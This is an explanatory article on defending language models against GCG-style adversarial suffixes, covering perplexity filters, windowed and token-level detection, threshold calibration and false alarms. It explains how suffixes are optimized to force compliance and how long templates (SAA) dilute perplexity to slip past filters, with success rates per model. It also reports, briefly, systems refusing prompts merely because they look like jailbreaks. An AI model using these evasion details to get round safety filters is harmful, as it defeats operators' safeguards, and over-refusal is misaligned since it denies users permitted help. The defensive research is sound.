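# Perplexity Filtering, Paraphrasing, Retokenization and Randomized Smoothing as Defenses Against Adversarial Suffixes

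## The optimized suffix and how a defense against it is scored

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, chosen by an algorithm, that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make a language model answer when it would otherwise refuse. The best-known method for finding these suffixes dates from July 2023, and most of its output looks like nonsense: fragments of words, stray punctuation, bits of code. Within months, researchers had proposed several defenses that need little computation and work on the incoming text without changing the model. A perplexity filter blocks text that looks too improbable. Paraphrasing has a second model reword the prompt, and retokenization splits the same text into different pieces. Randomized smoothing runs several randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the results. All of these defenses rely on properties that the suffix has because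 of how the algorithm finds it.

### What the search rewards

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It builds a reply one token at a time, using the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Training on internet text leaves it able to produce a lot of harmful material, so developers train it further to refuse harmful requests, usually with a short apology. This safety training seems to have a shallow effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) concluded that it mainly changes the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of a reply. If a reply starts by complying with a harmful request, the rest tends to comply too. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes the same weakness and cites earlier work in which the first refusing token typically fell within the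 first 20 tokens of output.

The 2023 method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), goes after that opening. As Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, set it up, the algorithm leaves the harmful request as it is and searches for a suffix of 20 tokens that minimizes

loss = −log p(agreeable opening | request + suffix)

A lower loss means the model is more likely to begin by agreeing. The rest of the answer does not affect the loss. The search uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try, since they indicate how the loss would change if a token were replaced.

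A single suffix, optimized over 25 requests, worked on 98% of 100 unseen requests to Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and on 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes optimized on open models also worked on commercial models whose gradients the researchers could not see. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2.

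The loss has two consequences. First, the suffix is improbable as text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and only a tiny fraction of them are readable English. The loss doesn't reward readability, so the search is unlikely to find one of these. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) note in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that unconstrained attacks typically produce gibberish, which has high perplexity. Perplexity is the usual measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

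The suffix is also fragile. The algorithm keeps an exact combination of tokens because it scored well, without requiring similar combinations to score well too. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing a small share of a suffix's characters usually disables it. Even writing the suffix out as text can cause problems, because its tokens may split differently inside a longer prompt. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had to allow for this in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. But if the suffix itself is unchanged, it can still work with a different request, and even on a different model, as the transfer results show.

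A jailbreak, which is any prompt that gets around safety training, doesn't need either property. Both result from terms missing from GCG's loss, and an attacker can add those terms.

### Blocking the prompt or changing it

Jain and colleagues borrowed their categories of defense, including detection and preprocessing, from research on image classifiers, which attackers had been fooling with small changes to pixels for a decade. Detection decides whether the model should see a prompt, without altering it. The perplexity filter is a detection defense that relies on the suffix being improbable text. Preprocessing changes every prompt before the model sees it. Paraphrasing and retokenization both do this, in the hope that the change will disable a fragile suffix but leave a harmless request intact. SmoothLLM, the best-known form of randomized smoothing for language models, also alters the prompt,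 but it makes many altered copies and compares the model's replies to them.

A detector can mistakenly reject a harmless user's prompt. A preprocessing defense rejects no prompts, but its errors can make the model's answers worse, which is harder to notice and count than a rejection.

### What the scores mean

The basic measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a response judged harmful. Robey and colleagues write it as an average over n pairs of a request G and a suffix S:

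ASR = (1/n) Σ JB(LLM(G + S))

where JB is a judge that returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. A defense should bring the ASR down. How far down depends on a second number, the unattacked rate, which is the ASR of the same requests with no suffix. A perfect suffix defense would restore that level and would have no particular reason to go below it.

The ASR is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model complies when there is no suffix. Suppose models A and B each comply with 90 of 100 harmful requests when the suffix is present, and a defense lowers both to 30. Without the suffix, A complies with 30 of the requests and B with 2. The defense has therefore cancelled the suffix's effect on A, and the remaining 30 are failures of safety training, which suffix defenses aren't designed to fix. The suffix raised B's compliance by 88 percentage points and the defense removed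 60 of them, or 68%, so the attacker still gains 28 requests.

Real models differ by more than this. Jain and colleagues measured an ASR of 79% with the suffix and 5% without it on Vicuna-7B, 96% and 31% on Guanaco-7B, another open model, and 96% and 95% on Alpaca-7B. Alpaca rarely refused even without a suffix, so a high ASR on it with a defense in place isn't evidence against the defense. Rewording or resplitting a request may also make a model more or less likely to refuse it, so the ASR without a suffix needs to be measured both with and without the defense.

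At least one industry benchmark has since paired the two rates. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) send each system the same requests plainly and in jailbreak form, and call the difference the Resilience Gap. Across eight open-weight systems (models whose parameters anyone can download), the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbreaks. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. One explanation Maple and colleagues offer is that these systems refuse because the prompt looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

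All of these rates are only as accurate as the judge that labels the responses. Many studies count a response as a success if it contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared this string matching with the majority view of three experts on 300 prompts and responses, and the two agreed only 56% of the time. A Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters, given a suitable prompt, agreed with the experts on 90.7%. String matching's errors are mostly harmless responses labelled as harmful. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026), Llama-2-7B-Chat with no suffix had a success rate of 39% by string matching and 0% according to two classifier models. Adding a suffix from a short GCG run raised the string-matching rate by 37 points to 76%, but the rate stayed at 0% according to both classifiers.

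A defense can also achieve a low ASR by making the model less useful. Robey and colleagues point out that a model which never produced any output would be a trivial defense. Defenses are therefore also scored on how they affect harmless use. For a detector, the measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that it flags. For other defenses, it is benign performance, which is how well the defended model does on harmless tasks compared with the undefended one.

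### AdvBench and AlpacaEval

The harmful requests in this literature come mostly from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built for GCG. It has 500 harmful strings, which the attacker must make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviors written as instructions, where any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. Work on defenses mostly uses the behaviors. Chao and colleagues complained that many datasets of this kind contain duplicates and requests that no model could fulfill, and they took only 18 of their own 100 harmful behaviors from AdvBench. They also wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each behavior, which tests over-refusal more strictly than everyday questions do. AdvBench is still used, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) runs most of its main experiments on a subset of 50 AdvBench behaviors.

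Harmless instructions usually come from AlpacaEval. Its instructions are from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which combined several open evaluation sets, using real conversations with a demonstration chatbot to guide the mix. The tested model and a fixed reference model answer the same instructions, a judge model picks the better answer in each pair, and the score is the tested model's win rate, the share of pairs it wins. According to the documentation of the *alpaca eval* software, the original reference was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which scores 50 by construction, and a later version uses GPT-4 Turbo. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), a study of GCG suffixes, still used the original reference and lists 805 instructions in the original set.

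A defended model's win rate is meaningful only when compared with that of the same model undefended, which for Vicuna was about 54% in the tests by Jain and colleagues. The Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warns that the judge models may favor longer answers, so a defense that shortens replies could lower the win rate without making the replies worse. Jain and colleagues used the AlpacaEval instructions to test for both kinds of side effect, counting how many instructions a perplexity filter flagged and measuring how far preprocessing lowered the win rate.

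### What the attacker knows

A static attack is prepared against the undefended model and then replayed against the defended one, while an adaptive attack is designed with the defense in mind. The gap between them is wide for suffixes in particular, because the search that produces a plain GCG suffix does not penalize unreadable or fragile text. Chao and colleagues state formally that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. Stopping every static suffix is therefore a necessary but easy test for a defense.

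Attackers also differ in how much access they have. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and the defense, including their parameters. A gray-box attacker lacks key parts, such as the weights of the model or of the filter in front of it. Many papers also describe black-box attackers, who can only send queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who see the model's output probabilities from those who see only its text. GCG needs gradients, so an attacker without the weights has to optimize the suffix on another model and hope that it transfers.

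Researchers disagree about which attackers a defense should withstand. Jain and colleagues treat white-box robustness as an aspiration and gray-box robustness as the practical goal. They argue that someone with a model's weights can train away its refusals and doesn't need a suffix. They also limit the attacker's computation, because GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more of it than attacks on image models do, and they consider a defense valuable if it multiplies that amount. Nasr and colleagues reject the limit and assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power. They don't consider a defense secure in any strong sense if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. The gray-box setting describes most commercial services fairly well, but Jain and colleagues' argument about computation is weaker, because it holds only while the search stays slow.

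### GCG on newer models

In July 2026, Cakar and colleagues introduced Soft-GCG, which treats the choice of tokens as a continuous problem. It finished in about 2.5 minutes, while ordinary GCG took 81 on the same hardware. They tested it on Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. Measured by string matching, the ASR was 57.7% on the model with 1 billion parameters, 33.6% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. The smallest model, at 270 million, scored 100%, but the suffix had left it incoherent, and string matching counts incoherent text as success. They read the decline as consistent with larger and better safety-trained models being harder to jailbreak, at the limited compute they used. They chose not to try longer runs on larger models, partly out of concern for safety. They also caution that Gemma 3's very large vocabulary makes the search harder. That could make the whole family seem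 harder to jailbreak than other models, but all sizes share the vocabulary, so it does not obviously explain the decline.

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports lower attack success on larger models. With GPT-4o as the judge, the success rate was 62.6% on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% at 1 billion and 4.0% at 20 billion. The search budget was again modest, and the three models came from different developers. Hofer and colleagues studied the related problem of instructions hidden in the emails or web pages that an AI agent reads, and found that strings optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

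*SALSA* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a different kind of search, which learns a distribution of effective suffixes and samples from it. The reported ASR is 100% on both Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B, and the Mistral model is twice the size of the Gemma model on which Soft-GCG scored zero. Larger models may therefore have resisted attack in the GCG experiments as much because the search was weak as because their safety training was strong.

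## How a perplexity filter works and what it caught

A perplexity filter scores a prompt only by how improbable its tokens are. A harmful request in ordinary English should therefore get through, and the safety training of the model behind the filter has to deal with it.

### From token probabilities to a decision

For a prompt x of n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

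where the sum runs over all n tokens and p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to token i after the tokens before it. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −2.30 and −3.91, the average is −2.30, and exp(2.30) is 10. A perplexity of 10 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

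The filter then works like this:

1. The operator picks a scoring model. It can be the model that the filter protects or a separate one, often GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019.
2. The scoring model reads the prompt once, which yields a log-probability for every token.
3. The filter averages the log-probabilities, reverses the sign and takes the exponential.
4. It compares the result with a threshold that the operator fixed beforehand.
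5. If the perplexity is above the threshold, the filter blocks the prompt. Otherwise the prompt goes to the model unchanged.

A perplexity filter takes little computation because the scoring model reads the prompt but generates no text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google study of malicious instructions hidden in material that its Gemini models read, notes that the filter might add no computation if the served model does the scoring, since that model already computes the token probabilities. A separate scoring model requires an extra pass over the prompt.

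A filter that blocks a prompt usually returns a stock refusal. In *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the filter answered every blocked prompt with the same one-sentence apology. Jain and colleagues thought a filter could be more useful if the operator sent flagged prompts to another defense, such as paraphrasing, or used the flags to help identify malicious users, instead of discarding the prompts. With paraphrasing, a user whose prompt was wrongly flagged would have it reworded instead of refused.

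### Why a long request dilutes the suffix

The average in the formula covers the whole prompt, so the request counts as well as the suffix. If the request r has t_r tokens and the suffix s has t_s, then

log PPL(r + s) ≈ (t_r log PPL(r) + t_s log PPL(s)) / (t_r + t_s)

The log-perplexity of the prompt is approximately the average of the log-perplexities of the request and the suffix, weighted by length. The average would be exact if the suffix were scored with the request in front of it, but here the suffix is scored alone. That approximation seems reasonable for gibberish, which is improbable after almost anything.

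A 15-token request with a perplexity of 50 might be followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000. The natural logarithms are 3.91 and 9.21, their average weighted by token count is 6.94, and the perplexity of the whole prompt is about 1,030, or 20 times that of the request alone. If the same suffix follows a 200-token request with a perplexity of 20, the weighted average is 3.56 and the perplexity of the whole prompt is about 35.

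The second, longer prompt contains the same gibberish as the first, but it has a lower perplexity than the short request had without a suffix. Any threshold on whole-prompt perplexity that blocks the long prompt would therefore also block the short request without its suffix.

The same arithmetic explains why shorter attack prompts had higher perplexity, a pattern that at first looked like a property of the attacks. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) scored prompts with GPT-2 and found very high perplexities for those with adversarial suffixes. When they plotted perplexity against prompt length on logarithmic axes, these prompts fell along a straight, downward-sloping line, apparently following a power law.

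A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, reproduced the analysis. On the hand-written jailbreaks that both analyses used, its perplexities differed from the originals by only 0.2%, so the calculation was almost certainly the same. The post then replaced the real attacks with simulated ones based on four inputs, the length and perplexity of the request and of the suffix. Combining these with the weighted average gave points that lay on top of the real data.

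Rearranging the approximation shows why:

log PPL(r + s) ≈ log PPL(r) + [t_s / (t_r + t_s)] × [log PPL(s) − log PPL(r)]

The suffix raises the log-perplexity in proportion to its share of the tokens. GCG suffixes are all about the same length, so their share falls as the request grows, and over a limited range of lengths the decline looks roughly linear. The simulation and data were compared visually, and the post calls the assumption that the request doesn't affect the suffix a big one. But the weighted average follows almost directly from the definition of perplexity, so the explanation doesn't depend much on the quality of the fit. The post also plotted longer prompts, and near 1,000 tokens, those with a real adversarial suffix became hard to tell apart from those with a harmless placeholder.

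One response to dilution is to look at individual tokens. The LessWrong post proposes measuring how improbable each token was relative to the model's uncertainty about what would come next. The score is the token's −log p minus the entropy (the probability-weighted average of −log p over all possible next tokens), divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Ordinary text scores near 0, while suffix tokens often score between 0.5 and 1. The post gives examples but no detection rates.

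### Scoring short stretches

The more common response is windowed perplexity. The filter computes perplexity over short stretches of W tokens and compares the highest value with the threshold:

MaxPPL(x) = max over t of exp( −(1/W) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ), with i running from t + 1 to t + W

With a window of 10 tokens, both prompts in the example above score about 10,000 regardless of the request's length, because each has at least one window entirely inside the suffix.

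Jain and colleagues split the prompt into adjacent chunks, while *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) slides the window along one token at a time, as in the formula. The difference matters when a short suffix falls across the boundary between two chunks. If half of each chunk is suffix text that has a perplexity of 10,000 and the other half is ordinary text at 20, both chunks score √(20 × 10,000), or about 447. A sliding window would reach a position where it covers only suffix tokens and would score 10,000.

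Real values can be more extreme than these. In one example from Mura and colleagues, the highest score in any 10-token window of a plain request was about 85. Adding a GCG suffix to the same request raised it to about 324,000.

Checking a prompt in windows can cause more false positives, because the filter reacts to the oddest 10 tokens anywhere in the prompt, and a long harmless prompt is more likely to contain an odd stretch. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* lists code, web addresses and mathematics as text with naturally high perplexity. To keep the same false positive rate, the operator has to set a higher threshold for windows than for whole prompts. The higher threshold misses more adversarial suffixes when the scoring model gives gibberish and merely unusual text similar perplexities.

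### The test on five models

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter in 2023 on five open chat models with about 6 to 7 billion parameters each. They generated the suffixes with GCG, optimizing for 500 steps on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together. Each model computed the perplexity of the prompts it received. The threshold for the whole-prompt filter was the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, and the threshold for the windowed filter was the highest perplexity of any 10-token chunk in those requests. No AdvBench request could therefore trigger either filter without a suffix.

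The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacked prompts on ChatGLM-6B and none on Vicuna, Guanaco, Falcon or MPT. The windowed filter let none through on any of the five models.

The pass rate includes prompts that would have failed even without a filter. The suffixes had an unfiltered ASR of only 4% on ChatGLM and 12% on MPT, so blocking them prevented few harmful answers. The filter's results matter more for Falcon, Vicuna and Guanaco, where the unfiltered ASRs were 70%, 79% and 96%.

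The test was also easy because the suffixes were static and the prompts were short. AdvBench requests are typically a single sentence, so a 20-token suffix makes up a large part of the prompt. Mura and colleagues found that similar requests from HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, averaged 15 to 20 tokens, and that GCG roughly doubled their length. Because the rest of the prompt diluted the suffix so little, the filter could score the whole prompt at once instead of checking it in windows. Its success is good evidence that GCG suffixes are far more improbable than ordinary requests, but little evidence about how well it would detect suffixes in long prompts.

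### Why thresholds from different papers don't compare

Jiang and colleagues also set their threshold at the AdvBench maximum, which was 175.57. That number can't simply be reused in another filter, and a filter with a threshold of 500 isn't necessarily more lenient.

Thresholds in different papers may be in different units. Jain and colleagues compare the threshold with the average negative log-probability, without taking the exponential. On that scale 175.57 becomes 5.17, so the same cutoff can look 34 times larger in one paper than in another. The printed formula doesn't always show which scale a paper used. Jiang and colleagues print a formula without the exponential or the minus sign, but an average of log-probabilities can't be positive, so a threshold of 175.57 must refer to ordinary perplexity.

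The right threshold depends on the scoring model, even when the units are the same. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) calibrated a separate filter for each of four models on the same 5,000 harmless English messages, all of them first messages in real chatbot conversations. Each filter blocked anything that scored above the 90th percentile of those messages. The thresholds were 245 for Mistral-7B, 304 for Llama-3-70B, 378 for Llama-3-8B and 536 for Qwen2.5-7B. If a prompt scored 300 on all four models, only the Mistral filter would block it.

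Some of this spread probably comes from how the models split text into tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so two models can assign a text the same probability and still give it different perplexities. If the negative log-probabilities add up to 120, the perplexity is exp(120/30), or about 55, for a model that splits the text into 30 tokens, and exp(120/40), or about 20, for one that splits it into 40. But the two Llama models use the same tokenizer, so the gap between them reflects how well each one predicts ordinary messages.

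*SafeDecoding* (2024) sets its threshold by the AdvBench rule and uses GPT-2 as its scoring model, as Jiang and colleagues did. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies a similar rule to its own data, taking the lowest threshold that blocks none of the original prompts. Under such rules, the threshold depends only on the prompt with the highest perplexity, so adding prompts to the set can raise it but not lower it. Jiang and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests, so the full dataset might well have given them a higher threshold.

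Other researchers start from the false positive rate they are willing to accept. A threshold at the 90th percentile flags 10% of the calibration prompts by design. Mura and colleagues allowed only 0.5%, and the Gemini study fixed a rate on a set of harmless emails. This makes results easier to compare because readers can see the rate of false alarms on that set alongside the detection rate. At very low rates, though, a few unusual prompts can determine the threshold. Mura and colleagues used 600 harmless prompts, so their 0.5% limit allowed only three false positives.

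### Which model should do the scoring

The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) found that papers on attacks typically compute perplexity with the target model, while papers on defenses more often use one common model. Jain and colleagues are an exception, as they proposed a defense but used each model to score its own prompts.

Self-scoring needs no second model, but it requires the model's token probabilities, which the company running the model has but outside researchers often don't. For this reason, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* tested its filter only on Llama-3-8B. A separate scoring model can screen prompts for any model, and Jiang and colleagues used GPT-2 to do this for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at a time, so the LessWrong reproduction cut tokens from the start of longer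 prompts.

Mura and colleagues compared the options directly in an appendix to a paper that mainly presents an attack. They took 159 HarmBench requests and 13 open models, set every filter to a false positive rate of 0.5%, and measured how many attacks still succeeded. Besides GCG, they tried the Simple Adaptive Attack (SAA), which places a fixed template of about 500 tokens before an optimized suffix of about 25 tokens. SAA is therefore a practical case of dilution. The table gives the ASR in percent for four of the models. The separate scoring model in the last column is a version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training.

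| Defended model | Attack | No filter | Whole prompt, defended model scores | 10-token window, defended model scores | 10-token window, separate model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 79.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | SAA | 88.1 | 88.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | GCG | 89.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | SAA | 84.9 | 84.9 | 66.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen-7B | GCG | 79.3 | 12.0 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
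| Qwen-7B | SAA | 82.4 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-7B | GCG | 13.8 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-7B | SAA | 69.8 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The whole-prompt filter stopped nearly all GCG attacks, which agrees with the 2023 test, but it stopped none of the successful SAA attacks on the 13 models. The weighted average predicts this, since a template with a perplexity of 20 and a suffix with a perplexity of 10,000 would give the whole prompt a perplexity of about 27.

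Windowed filtering solved the problem for only some models. When Mistral-7B scored its own prompts, the ASR of SAA fell from 88% to zero, but with Qwen-7B it didn't change. On Gemma-7B, the windowed filter missed every successful GCG attack, although the whole-prompt filter had caught them all. That whole-prompt filter also blocked every plain harmful request that Gemma would have answered, so it was evidently reacting to something other than the suffix, perhaps to the shortness of the prompts.

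An ASR of 0% under a filter can also mislead because the filter blocks the whole prompt, not just the suffix, so the ASR can drop below the rate for requests with no suffix. Vicuna-13B complied with 34% of the plain requests, and the filter with the separate scoring model let all of those through, so an attacker facing that filter would do better without the suffix.

To choose the separate model, Mura and colleagues tried each of the 13 models as the scorer for the whole group, again with 10-token windows. Without a filter, the ASR of GCG averaged 30.7% across the defended models. Eight scorers reduced it to 0.0%. Qwen-7B left it at 15.5% and gpt-oss-20B, the largest of the 13, at 19.4%. Gemma-7B left it at 30.7%, so it stopped none of the successful attacks. Neither being larger nor being the model under attack seems to make a model a better scorer.

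The scorers differed more on SAA, which had an average ASR of about 54% without a filter. Eleven scorers left between 18% and 49%. Only two did better, versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B trained with representation rerouting, which left 6.2% and 0.8% respectively. This method trains a model so that harmful content disrupts its internal processing and cuts the answer short. Ordinary Llama-3-8B left 18.9%, so the extra training accounts for most of the improvement. The training might help because jailbreak text triggers the disruption, which would worsen the model's predictions for the tokens that follow and raise the perplexity. Plain harmful requests succeeded 9.8% of the time on average with or without the filter, so it was not simply detecting harmful requests.

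*LatentBreak* uses the rerouted Llama-3-8B as the scoring model for its main results. Mura and colleagues chose it for its performance against the same attacks they then reported, so its near-perfect results probably overstate somewhat how well it would perform against untested attacks.

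## False alarms on ordinary text, and detectors built to reduce them

A perplexity filter flags improbable text, which can include harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 harmless prompts with GPT-2, and some had perplexities ten times as high as those of prompts with GCG suffixes. A single threshold therefore can't block the suffixes without also blocking those harmless prompts.

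### Harmless prompts that score high

Many of the highest scores came from very short prompts. The first few tokens of a prompt have little or no context before them, so the model gives them low probabilities even when the text is ordinary. In a long prompt, the later tokens outweigh them in the average. Suppose the first three tokens have an average negative log-probability of 7 and the later ones average 3. A prompt of three tokens then has a perplexity of exp(7), or about 1,100, while a prompt of 30 tokens has a perplexity of exp(3.4), or about 30.

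Chat services receive many short messages. One of the datasets Alon and Kamfonas used contains people's conversations with GPT-4, and some of the messages are a single word or number, such as "continue", "yes" or "3". They make sense as replies, but the filter scored each message without the conversation before it, and for some of these short messages the calculation gave no valid perplexity. An operator could score a message together with the earlier conversation, which would give the model more context for its predictions.

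Short messages scored especially high if they contained code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from other languages. This is partly because the scoring model, GPT-2, learned mostly from web pages that people had selected for quality, so it predicts well-written English best. A model trained on more code or more languages might give the same messages lower scores. A better model would help less with web addresses, which often contain arbitrary identifiers. Web addresses matter particularly for AI agents. The filter in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, for example, scores only text that an outsider could have written, such as a retrieved email, and emails often contain links.

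The tokenizer adds to the problem for some languages. The tokenizer gives a string its own token only if the string was common enough in its training data, so text in a poorly covered language breaks into many short tokens. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter that uses this effect and needs no language model. The filter flags prompts with unusually few characters per token. It is meant to catch enciphered text rather than GCG suffixes, but text in a poorly covered language could plausibly trigger it too.

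### From a rate to a number of false alarms

Jain and colleagues measured false positives by running their filters on the AlpacaEval instructions. The table gives the percentage of these harmless prompts that passed.

| Model | Whole-prompt filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 88.94 | 85.22 |
| Falcon-7B | 97.27 | 96.15 |
| Guanaco-7B | 94.29 | 83.85 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 95.65 | 97.52 |
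| MPT-7B | 92.42 | 92.92 |
| Average | 93.71 | 91.13 |

The whole-prompt filter therefore flagged 6.3% of the instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues round both rates up to about one in ten, and they call losing that many harmless requests untenable.

The AlpacaEval instructions are more varied than the AdvBench requests used to set the thresholds, so some of them unsurprisingly exceeded the AdvBench maximum. Passing every AdvBench request is weak evidence of how a filter will treat ordinary users' prompts.

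A 6.3% false positive rate matters more when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, and 100 of them carry an adversarial suffix. Wrongly flagging 6.3% of the rest would produce about 63,000 false alarms. Even if the filter caught all 100 attacks, only about one flagged prompt in 630 would be an attack. A rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and about one flagged prompt in 11 would be an attack. The rate would have to fall to 0.01% for half of the flagged prompts to be attacks.

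AlpacaEval is too small to measure false positive rates as low as 0.1%. A filter with that rate would flag about one of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions on average, and could easily flag none or two.

### Adding the prompt's length

Alon and Kamfonas tried to reduce false alarms by giving the detector the prompt's length as well as its perplexity. They ran GCG against Vicuna-7B on 67 AdvBench behaviors, which took 50 hours on one GPU and produced 1,407 prompts. They added 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4.

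The harmless prompts came from seven datasets. Two thirds of them, 116,862, were instructions from a collection called Tapir. The others were 24,926 questions from Platypus, a collection for training scientific and logical reasoning; 15,143 reading-comprehension prompts from SQuAD-v2 and BoolQ; 10,000 prompts about Python code; 6,994 messages from the GPT-4 conversations; and 998 passages from DocRED, a dataset for extracting facts from documents. Attacks made up less than 1% of the total.

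Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2. The rest scored above 200, except for some whose suffix was still the search's starting placeholder. Alon and Kamfonas found that these didn't work as attacks and disregarded them.

To compare detectors they used the F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. In terms of counts, it is

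F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. A missed attack therefore costs as much as four false alarms. The best single threshold was about 1,000. The alternative was a classifier made of many small decision trees, which they trained on perplexity and length in tokens. The table gives the F2 scores on the test set in percent.

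| Detector | All attacks | Without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2 | 91.6 |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2 | 99.1 |

The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. Those jailbreaks are ordinary prose, and their perplexities were in the same range as those of harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas write that every prompt the classifier missed was a human-written jailbreak, but by their own counts it also missed four GCG prompts.

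The classifier caught 355 attacks and missed 27, so its F2 of 94.2% implies only one or two false alarms among about 26,000 harmless test prompts. By the same arithmetic, the threshold of 1,000 raised a few dozen false alarms and the threshold of 400 raised about 260, or 1%. At the classifier's rate, most alarms would be real even in the million-prompt illustration, at least if the harmless prompts were like the ones it was trained on. But the test prompts came from the same seven datasets as the training prompts, and Alon and Kamfonas say that data closer to real use would be better.

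Length helps partly because an attack has to contain both a request and a suffix. A two-word message can't hold both, so the classifier can safely let very short messages through even when their perplexity is high. This should also be true on other data.

The classifier is less reliable on longer prompts. The attacks all combined a short request with a suffix of GCG's default length, so their lengths fell within a narrow range that an attacker can easily exceed by writing a longer request. A longer request also dilutes the suffix's effect on perplexity, as in the earlier example, where a prompt with a 200-token request had an overall perplexity of only 35. Many harmless prompts have the same length and perplexity, so no classifier that uses only these two numbers could distinguish them from the attack, whatever its training data. The classifier could also mistake a 40-token line of code for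 an attack, because the code might match a typical GCG prompt in both length and perplexity.

### Labelling each token

Looking at individual tokens avoids the dilution. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) label every token as either normal text or part of a suffix. They presented the method at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

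A single improbable token isn't good evidence of an attack, since ordinary text contains rare words and names. A GCG suffix is a run of improbable tokens next to one another. The method therefore looks for the labels c₁ … cₙ, each 0 for normal or 1 for suffix, that minimize

Σ [ (1 − cᵢ)(−log pᵢ) + cᵢ(log V + μ) ] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ|

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i and V is the number of printable tokens. A token with the normal label costs its negative log-probability. A token with the suffix label costs a fixed amount, as if the attacker had picked it at random from all printable tokens, and μ adjusts that cost up or down. Every switch between the two labels costs λ, which Hu and colleagues set to 20.

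Suppose the suffix label adds a penalty of 10 per token, the normal label adds the token's negative log-probability, and each switch between labels adds 20. For a rare word in the middle of a sentence with a negative log-probability of 15, the suffix label would lower the penalty by 5, but labelling that word alone takes two switches, which add 40, so it remains normal. For a run of 20 tokens at the end of the prompt that average 12, the suffix label would lower the penalty by 40 and needs only one switch, which adds 20. The method therefore labels the whole run as a suffix, including any probable tokens in it.

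The method would label each token separately if λ were zero and give the whole prompt one label if λ were extremely large. The latter amounts to a filter on whole-prompt perplexity. The method ignores the first token's probability because Hu and colleagues found that it often caused a false alarm. A second version returns probabilities instead of labels, including the probability that the prompt contains any suffix. Both versions need one pass of a scoring model and a calculation whose running time grows in proportion to the prompt's length.

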